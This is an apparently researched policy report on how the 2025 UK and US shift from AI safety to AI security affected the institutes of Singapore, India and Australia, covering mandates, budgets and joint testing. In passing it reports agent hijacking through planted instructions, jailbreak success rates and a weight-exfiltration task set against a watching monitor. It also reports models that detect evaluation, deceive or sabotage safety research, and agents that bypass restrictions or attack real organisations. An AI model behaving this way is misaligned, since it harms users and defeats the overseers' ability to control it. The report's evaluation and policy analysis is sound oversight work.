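# How the 2025 change from AI safety to AI security in the UK and the US affected the institutes of Singapore, India and Australia

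## What AI safety institutes do, and where Singapore, India and Australia stood in early 2025

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence, usually without power to compel companies. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI under either name). In June 2025 the US government turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By then Singapore had designated an institute, India had announced one and Australia had promised one.

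*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies a common design among the early institutes, based on the British, American and Japanese cases. Each institute is a government body with mostly technical staff and no regulatory powers. It works on the safety of advanced AI systems and leaves the rest of AI policy to other agencies. Having no regulatory powers spares a new institute much bureaucracy and political trouble, but it also means the institute depends on companies to give its testers access voluntarily. The European Union's AI Office, which does the work of a safety institute alongside other duties, is an exception because it can enforce the EU's AI Act.

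### What the institutes test, and for what

Most of the testing concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This includes the newest model behind ChatGPT but not a bank's fraud filter, however good, because the filter is not general-purpose. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, quote a definition under which a frontier model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced current models. Because that standard rises as models improve, a tester who obtained access to last year's best model has to request access to this year's.

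An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. In one set of evaluations from 2024, UK AISI staff checked whether users could "jailbreak" models, or bypass their safeguards, to produce illegal or toxic content. They also measured the models' expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, usefulness in cyberattacks, and ability to carry out a series of actions without a human in charge.

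Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its release, while the company can still repair the safeguards or hold the model back. The Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney wrote in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations) that UK AISI had this kind of early access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments endorsed at the 2023 summit, distinguished intentional misuse from problems of control. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as a criminal who has a model write code to break into a hospital's network. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that a system causes harm by pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) might get around a restriction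 to finish its task. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said in July 2026 that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way".

Loss of control is probably the harder of the two to test for. Some research suggests that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, according to the International AI Safety Report. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, discussed this finding before India's 2026 AI summit. Passing a short, recognisable test may therefore be weak evidence that a system is safe, and designing a better test takes skilled people.

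In 2023, "safety" covered both misuse and loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, so the early institutes' remit already included much of what a ministry might now call security. Bias and fairness were less central to it, and some analysts cited by Araujo and colleagues thought the early institutes risked neglecting them.

Institutes also do research alongside their testing. UK AISI has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and in 2024 the US institute drafted guidance for developers on managing misuse risk. Institutes also advise their governments on new risks and gaps in the rules. They exchange methods and findings, partly under bilateral agreements and partly through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), whose members first met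 in San Francisco in November 2024. The Seoul Statement, which led to the Network, called for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes but, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* points out, did not define specific goals or mechanisms.

### Why a small institute leans on the larger ones

A small institute needs test methods, staff expertise, introductions to companies and political backing, but can seldom produce them alone. It gets much of each from the larger institutes, so a change in the UK or the US could affect any of them.

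Araujo and colleagues describe the UK and the US as "upstream" countries, which write the tests and benchmarks. Japan planned to use evaluations from its partners and ruled out doing its own research and development. Araujo and colleagues thought Canada and the EU might do much the same, given their resources, talent and access to the top companies. An Australian or Indian institute, starting later and with less money, was unlikely to be in a better position.

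An evaluation needs tasks, software to run them and a rule for scoring the answers, and UK AISI makes some of this freely available. Its testing platform, Inspect, is open-source, and DSIT (2026), the British science and technology department, calls it an international reference point. A new British policy could not withdraw software that anyone can already download, but it could change which tests British staff write next. That would also change what an institute relying on those tests evaluates. Singapore is less exposed to such a change because it has its own open-source evaluation tool, Moonshot, which it has used in joint testing with other Network members, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*.

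Expertise is scarcer than software, and the British and American institutes hired some of the best-known researchers in the field. They included Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on having AI systems debate each other as a safety method. Staff at smaller institutes can learn from such people through joint tests and technical exchanges. But the US institute had around a dozen staff in 2024, so a handful of departures, or an order to spend less time on foreign partners, would have left those partners with much less to learn from.

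The institutes cannot demand access to companies' models, so they depend on goodwill. In a ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, the British government said that its tests relied on partnerships with frontier developers and promised to share the research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). An ally that wants to examine a model itself, rather than read the results, still has to persuade the developer. Chaney writes that Australia had no opportunity to test Mythos and attributes Britain's success to money, which is only part of the explanation. Araujo and colleagues credit government status, because companies know that stronger enforcement may follow if they refuse to cooperate. That threat presumably carries more weight in the US or the UK than in countries where the developer does little business. UK AISI or the US institute could make up some of the difference by speaking to the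 developer on a smaller partner's behalf.

Political backing is harder to measure. Mohanty and Bharadwaj describe a "Bletchley effect", in which governments set up institutes one after another following Britain's example. That precedent helps a minister defend the expense. When Australia's government finally announced its institute, both ministers present referred to the commitment made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 (transcript in Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). If Britain and the US drop the word "safety", a minister elsewhere loses some of that justification, or may find it easier to ask for money for security.

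### The three starting positions

On 22 May 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) as the country's AI safety institute, as NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) announced. The centre does the technical work, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, sets baseline policy and deals with foreign institutes. The centre's grant dates from October 2022, before anyone had proposed an AI safety institute, and its purposes include helping companies bring trust technologies to market and training 100 research specialists. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* observed that such a body has to balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI. Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell in October 2024 whether Singapore's institute worked like the British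 and American ones. Singapore was therefore interested in practical and commercial uses of AI well before the UK renamed its institute, and any explanation of a later emphasis on them has to account for that earlier interest.

In early 2025 India was only announcing its institute. Some accounts date the IndiaAI Safety Institute to January 2025, while others, including the Atlantic Council's, give March 2024, which is too early. On 7 March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme for computing capacity, data, skills and start-ups, with "Safe & Trusted AI" as one of its seven pillars. In June 2024 Mohanty and Bharadwaj were still urging the government to open a discussion on whether India needed a safety institute. On 20 December 2024 a member of the upper house asked whether the institute would advise or regulate. In its answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information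 Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the government referred only to a consultation on the institute's framework, scope and operating model.

On 30 January 2025, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that India was setting up an AI safety institute, according to the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025). The institute would follow a hub-and-spoke model, with universities, research institutes and private partners joining a central hub and taking up projects. Its research would use Indian datasets and suit the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. India announced these plans fifteen days before Britain renamed its institute, so their local emphasis cannot have been a response to the new name. At the Seoul summit, India had not joined the ten countries and the EU that signed the statement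 of intent for the Network, although it took part in the broader ministerial statement.

Australia, by contrast, had a seat in the Network but no institute. It had signed at Seoul and committed there to creating one, but ministers announced the funding only in late 2025 and expected the Australian AISI to start work in early 2026. In February 2025, Australia therefore had no institute mandate, staff or testing programme that the British and American changes could affect. Any influence they had would have to be on the design of the institute, which the Australian government planned after both changes.

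### Budgets and staff

Official figures give a rough idea of the differences in funding between these bodies, though they do not all measure the same thing. DSIT (2025) lists UK AISI separately in its research budget. The American figures for 2026 come from a letter by members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), and from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a set of slides from CAISI's parent agency. For India, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) gives a figure for the Safe & Trusted AI pillar but does not break it down further. Singapore's grant pays for the whole Digital Trust Centre over five years, a period given in OpenGov Asia's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million to Bolster Digital Trust Capabilities*. The Australian figure is from the Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook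 2025–26*. Canada, another mid-sized member of the Network, is included for comparison, and the period of its funding comes from AAP's *AI on a budget*.

| Body | Budget and years | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | More than 100 technical staff (2025–26) | DSIT; DSIT |
| US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | $10 million for 2024/25; $10 million allocated for fiscal 2026, or $11.0 million on NIST's slides; $28.0 million requested for fiscal 2027 | Around a dozen in 2024 (researchers' figure); no official figure found | Araujo and colleagues; *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*; Gates and Szakal |
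| Singapore AISI | S$50 million over five years from October 2022, for the whole Digital Trust Centre | No official figure found | Singapore AI Safety Institute; OpenGov Asia |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | No separate figure found; 20.46 crore rupees (204.6 million) over five years for the whole Safe & Trusted AI pillar, approved in 2024 | No official figure found | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
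| Australian AISI | A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26; A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 | No official figure found | Australian Government |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | No official figure found | Araujo and colleagues; AAP |

The correct Australian total is A$29.8 million, which also appears in a table for the Senate from DISR, the industry department. AAP and Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025) give A$29.9 million, the sum of the budget's rounded yearly amounts (3.6, 10.5, 7.8 and 8.0). Weatherall's figure of A$29.4 million matches neither official document. These differences are trivial compared with the gap between Australia and Britain, since Chaney puts UK AISI's funding at 16 times Australia's. India's pillar has about 0.2 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's money, and the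 institute has to share the pillar's portion with other projects.

The American body was always closer in money and staff to the small institutes than to UK AISI. IFP, a US think tank, puts its fiscal 2026 resources nearer $15 million when part of a government loan is included, which is still far below the British level. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) called it "tiny" and noted that it had no permanent leader. It has changed its name again, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its influence with foreign partners came more from being part of the government of the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based than from its size.

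## What the UK and the US changed in name, mandate and work

A government can change an institute's name, written mandate or work without changing the other two. CAISI's second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed only the name. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered that artificial intelligence become "super intelligence" in official usage. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government adopted the term, although some experts thought it more an aspiration than a description. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), renamed the centre accordingly. The centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the six tasks that CAISI received in June 2025, almost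 word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

In 2025, British ministers added crime to UK AISI's mandate and excluded bias, but most of its existing research continued. The American commerce secretary assigned CAISI tests for dangerous capabilities, along with duties in foreign trade and in the competition with rival countries.

### The British mandate after February 2025

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government explained in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks, commit fraud or produce child sexual abuse material.

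The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. According to the release, the institute would also partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI. That partnership may not have been new. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "continue to work closely" with the laboratory.

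Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". Anyone can download and run an open (strictly, open-weight) model, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers. The instruction mattered because the institute had built its work on partnerships with leading companies. The makers of a foreign open model might have no such partnership, but testers can still download the model and examine it.

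The institute's mandate narrowed most clearly on bias and freedom of speech, on which it would "not focus". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that its staff were scientists and that deciding what counted as bias was not their job. In his letter, he assigned the subject to other programmes in the same department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

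UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reported that the rebrand had removed a focus on bias, copyright and freedom of speech, and that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact had objected. "Removed" probably overstates the change, because Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that bias was marginal to the early institutes' work. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its posts, has 25 entries from before the renaming, and none mentions bias or freedom of speech in its title or summary. Work on bias could still have grown, but after February 2025 UK AISI's staff had a minister's instruction not to let it.

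Loss of control stayed in the British institute's mandate, although ministers gave it much less publicity than crime and weapons. The government's press release does not mention it explicitly, but Kyle told the Munich audience that losing oversight of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and wrote to Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

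### Whether UK AISI's work changed

Kyle also promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that the focus had been on security from the start. The same release announced a new team, so the promise was not literally true. A more useful question is whether UK AISI dropped or cut back its research on risks that few people would call security risks.

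It published a research agenda on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, staff set out six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific skill that could serve medicine or weapons
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, which covers loss of control
- societal resilience, or the effects of wide deployment on the economy and society
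- human influence, which covers manipulation and deception by AI

Ministers had said nothing specific about the last two in February. The agenda was wider than the mandate as Kyle had presented it.

The criminal misuse team had already started work. With other parts of government, staff wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, including one for ways to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded the requests many times, put them to a range of models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial help would suggest weak refusal training. The institute acknowledged that the method was limited to text and single exchanges, and that it measured whether a model complied rather than whether its answer would make a criminal more effective.

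Work on autonomous systems was at least as developed. Staff had broken down a model's ability to copy itself across the internet into the smaller skills it requires, and had built a benchmark of 50 tasks to measure it. In one task, the model had to finish a legitimate job while smuggling out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), with a second model watching for the theft. The team also borrowed fault tree analysis, a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that traces a disaster back through the failures that would have to precede it.

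The institute's posts show that its research on loss of control grew after it was renamed in February 2025. Its first posts labelled "Control", about how to restrain a system that may have the wrong goals, appeared that April. In November 2025 the institute described testing three Claude models, one of them not yet released, for misalignment (goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend). In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 alignment research projects, from a fund that had reached £27 million with partners' contributions. In April 2026 it reported on whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research.

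The AI Security Institute also continued its research on society. It gave its Societal Resilience team the job of monitoring how people deploy frontier AI in different settings and advising the government on the risks, including operators relying on wrong outputs. Four posts since the renaming are labelled "Human Influence", compared with one before it. They cover persuasion by chatbots (published in *Science* in December 2025), flattery of users, whether AI systems admit to being AI, and whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. The voter study comes fairly close to the political speech that Kyle had said the institute would leave alone. In early 2026, staff also ran a pilot study on productivity at work, which is hard to describe as security research.

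The effects of the new emphasis are easier to see in crime and cyber work. The institute launched a Challenge Fund in March 2025 for research into preventing misuse, according to techUK (2025), a trade association. By July it was advertising for someone to lead its criminal misuse work. In December it published its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and in early 2026 it published a way of measuring how far models assist fraud. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to the AI Security Institute's description of itself.

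The rapid improvement in frontier models' cyber abilities is at least one other cause of the growth in cyber testing. In 2026 the institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks these models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its multi-step attack simulations. The institute would have tested these abilities under its old name too. Its work on criminal misuse is more likely to be a result of the change, because ministers created the team for it and announced that team together with the new name.

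Work on safety cases did become less visible, but it continued. The last post labelled "Safety Cases" dates from 10 February 2025, four days before Kyle's speech. That May, the institute published an example of a safety case for misuse safeguards, and the agenda included sketches of safety cases among its methods for autonomous systems.

Kyle's promise was mostly accurate for published work. UK AISI added work on crime, expanded its work on control, kept its research on society and lost little of its work on bias. But the institute withheld its dual-use science plans from the agenda, and Kyle said in Munich that results from the tests of foreign and open models would go to allies and not to the public. Outsiders cannot tell how the institute now divides staff time between secret national security work and everything else.

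### The six tasks given to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June 2025 in sharper language. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would remain within NIST and act as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick gave it six tasks:

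1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversaries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
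4. Look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system).
5. Coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

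Before the change, the US institute already wrote guidelines, made voluntary agreements and tested models for dangerous capabilities. It had drafted guidance on misuse risk and, with UK AISI, had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours oversight of AI, welcomed the new list because it kept model evaluation and work on security vulnerabilities. The group's president, Brad Carson, was more concerned about whether Congress would give CAISI enough resources and authority.

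The phrase "demonstrable risks" narrows the research most. Lutnick did not define it, but it probably covers any danger that testers can show in an experiment today. A stricter reading, limited to risks that have already caused harm, would exclude most of what any safety institute studies, including AI-assisted biological weapons, and biosecurity is one of Lutnick's own examples. In June 2025, testers could easily show that a model knew about pathogens. It was harder to show that a model would resist its operators, and all three of Lutnick's examples involve people misusing AI. Kyle's letter, by contrast, argued for studying future risks before anyone knew their full extent.

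Even so, the phrase does not permanently exclude loss of control. It sets a standard of evidence that a risk can meet later even if it fails at first. The words "such as" also leave the list of examples open. A CAISI director could therefore choose to study loss of control, but was not instructed to.

The attention to adversaries' models is a larger departure. Kyle also wanted UK AISI to test foreign models, on the principle that a security risk should be treated the same wherever it comes from. But Lutnick's list separates systems by nationality and includes questions that a safety tester would not normally ask, such as how many people have adopted a foreign model and which country is ahead. A low score for a Chinese model can therefore serve both as a warning to its users and as advertising for its American rivals.

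The British documents contain no equivalent of CAISI's duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Kyle's assurance to companies that UK AISI's tests were no barrier to market access concerned only British conduct. Lutnick asked CAISI, a technical body, to represent US commercial interests to other governments, including some of its partners in testing. "Burdensome" is undefined, so it is unclear whether an Australian or Indian rule requiring developers to hand over a model for testing would qualify. CAISI's staff could share methods with a foreign institute while opposing its government's rules.

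### What CAISI did with the new mandate

CAISI began evaluating Chinese models early. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models led by the most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

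The security results were more striking. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, to make the agent follow them instead of doing its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did.

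A company choosing a model could use the hijacking and jailbreaking figures regardless of its view of American policy. Lutnick's summary was that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The claim about danger goes well beyond the measurements, which covered three models from one developer.

Later reports followed the same pattern with less publicity. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that the model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, scored 40 per cent on a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5, but slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. When asked about sensitive topics, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and it was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier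 by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that in spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models.

By July 2026 the British and American bodies were jointly testing a Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main experiments. The first gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scored how far they got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the second, models had to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

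In one of its ten attempts, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that their network had no active defenders, so the result is a poor guide to how the model would perform against a well-run company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI had separately found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The UK and US governments therefore had the same practical reason to study Chinese open models, although their mandates were worded differently.

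CAISI's published evaluations give a lopsided view of its work because the centre has not published most of its testing. The model evaluations from after June 2025 on NIST's list of the centre's publications assess Chinese models and compare them with American ones. Before the change, the US institute had published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in their own right. But NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of 5 May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

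In the same announcement, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the developers that had agreed to testing before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Lutnick's list had mentioned only unclassified evaluations, so within a year the work had moved closer to the national security agencies than the mandate required.

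The centre's position then weakened. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026), and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed. In November, ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it prominence and money.

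CAISI continued to work on how to test models after its reports on individual models had stopped. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The government chose the topic, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) traces the partnership to February 2025, before Lutnick's announcement. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. On 24 November CAISI opened a draft guide for public comment, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model.

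Congress may still change the centre's mandate. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced a bill to put the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

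### Six risks under the two mandates

The table shows which of six risks each mandate covers. "In" means an official description of the institute's task names the risk or plainly covers it, and "out" means officials excluded the risk or did not mention it. The entries for the earlier US institute are the least certain, because they are based on its published work and the Bletchley Declaration, not on a list of tasks like Lutnick's.

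| Risk | UK AISI before February 2025 | UK AISI since | US institute before June 2025 | CAISI since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | In | In, by name | In | In, by name |
| Help with cyberattacks | In | In, by name | In | In, by name |
| Loss of control | In | In, by name | Probably in | Out of the six tasks; in its guidance from October 2026 |
| Bias | In, at the margin | Out, by name | In, at the margin | Out, except for political slant in adversaries' models |
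| Failures in less-used languages | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Data leaks by AI agents | Unclear | In, as part of work on autonomous systems | Unclear | In, as part of system security |

Weapons and cyberattacks are in under every mandate. The changes fall on bias and, in the American case, on loss of control.

The words "safety" and "security" are little help in sorting risks such as data leaks by AI agents. Suppose a company's AI assistant, which can read the customer database, sends part of it to an outside address. A criminal may have hidden an instruction in an email that the assistant read. This is the hijacking that CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models, and it is an ordinary security problem. The assistant may instead have copied the data out as the quickest way to finish its job, despite a rule against it. That is a small loss of control, which people in 2023 called a safety problem.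 Or the assistant may have confused two addresses. The customers are equally exposed in all three cases, and an investigator may need days to establish which one happened.

American agencies have begun to treat these cases together. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued joint guidance on "control incidents", which the NSA (2026) defines as significant real-world actions by agents "outside of the user's intent". Its examples are agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data and break into systems. The following month NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that covers attacks on AI systems alongside harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. By then American agencies were treating loss of control as part of cybersecurity, although it was still not one of the six tasks.

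UK AISI reached the same point by accident. In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation of whether a model could help an attacker, its staff found that AI agents had themselves taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October the institute examined why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (compromising software that others rely on in order to reach them), and it published the analysis as an investigation of alignment failures. By then, loss of control was a demonstrable risk by Lutnick's standard.

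Bias and security overlap more than the exclusions imply. When CAISI counts how many Communist Party talking points a Chinese model endorses, it is measuring political slant, and the same methods would work equally well on an American model. Lutnick's list treats this slant as foreign influence, so whether the test falls within the mandate depends on the developer's nationality. The list does not cover a model that rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group, whoever made it.

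Failures in less-used languages are outside all four mandates, though both institutes have run tests in several languages. CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages to see in which one censorship was strongest, and a UK AISI benchmark from June 2026 checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. Neither test would catch a model that gives a patient the wrong dose in Khmer but the right one in English. If the same model refused to help with a nerve agent in English but complied in Khmer, that weakness would fall within the British and American mandates. Testers would need Khmer speakers to find either failure.

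## The international network of institutes after the change

Singapore and Australia belong to the Network alongside UK AISI and CAISI. The Network kept "safety" in its name for almost ten months after Britain renamed its institute. In December 2025 the members dropped the word from the name and made measuring AI their common subject. The United States remained a member, but American officials gave different reasons for taking part than they had before.

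### From safety to measurement

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their officials launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as its first chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members' institutes as technical organisations that advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce harm. It sets four priorities: researching risks and capabilities, developing common practices for testing, sharing approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and including countries at every level of development.

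According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria don't specify any particular risk. Members went further only on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images or impersonations used for fraud. They wrote a joint research agenda on it, and governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million. Australia's national science agency was to spend A$2.2 million a year.

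A year later the vocabulary was different. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release of 9 December 2025, uses "safety" only in the Network's old name and never uses "risk". Officials wrote about measuring capabilities, building public trust and encouraging adoption, which they expected to bring jobs and business opportunities. They attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. This explains little, because faster development would be an equally good reason to spend more time on risk. A day earlier, Hersey and Yoo (2025), reporters at the regulatory news service MLex who had seen a draft document, described the change as a rebrand to remove "safety" from the Network's title.

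The new name suits CAISI's mandate, which includes voluntary standards and guidelines for measurement. It suits UK AISI less obviously, because that institute does a growing amount of research on loss of control. No record was found of who proposed the name, so American pressure is a plausible but unproven explanation.

The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time. The press release describes the role only as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement, and Adam Beaumont of UK AISI said the focus would be on supporting partners to develop practical tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, sets the more definite task for the year of turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance. None of these documents gives the coordinator authority over another member's work.

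The US continued to attend meetings. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among those present in Vancouver in July 2025, about six weeks after Lutnick's announcement, and CAISI hosted the December meeting in San Diego. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for US interests. The US already had some commercial motives in 2024, when its fact sheet expressed the hope of avoiding a "patchwork of global governance" that could hamper innovation. But the fact sheet also included a commitment to AI safety, which the 2026 statement does not repeat.

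UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published on 23 July 2026, lists the same ten members. India is not among them, although the Network had planned to meet at India's AI summit that February. A news search under the Network's name found no later change in membership.

### Three joint testing exercises

Several members run common tests on the same models and compare their methods in a joint testing exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported on a pilot just before the San Francisco meeting. Its next report, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), came out on 10 February 2025, four days before Britain renamed its institute. The latest exercise dates from 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*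 (2025). No Network-wide exercise was found from after the Network changed its name.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud); UK (cybersecurity) |
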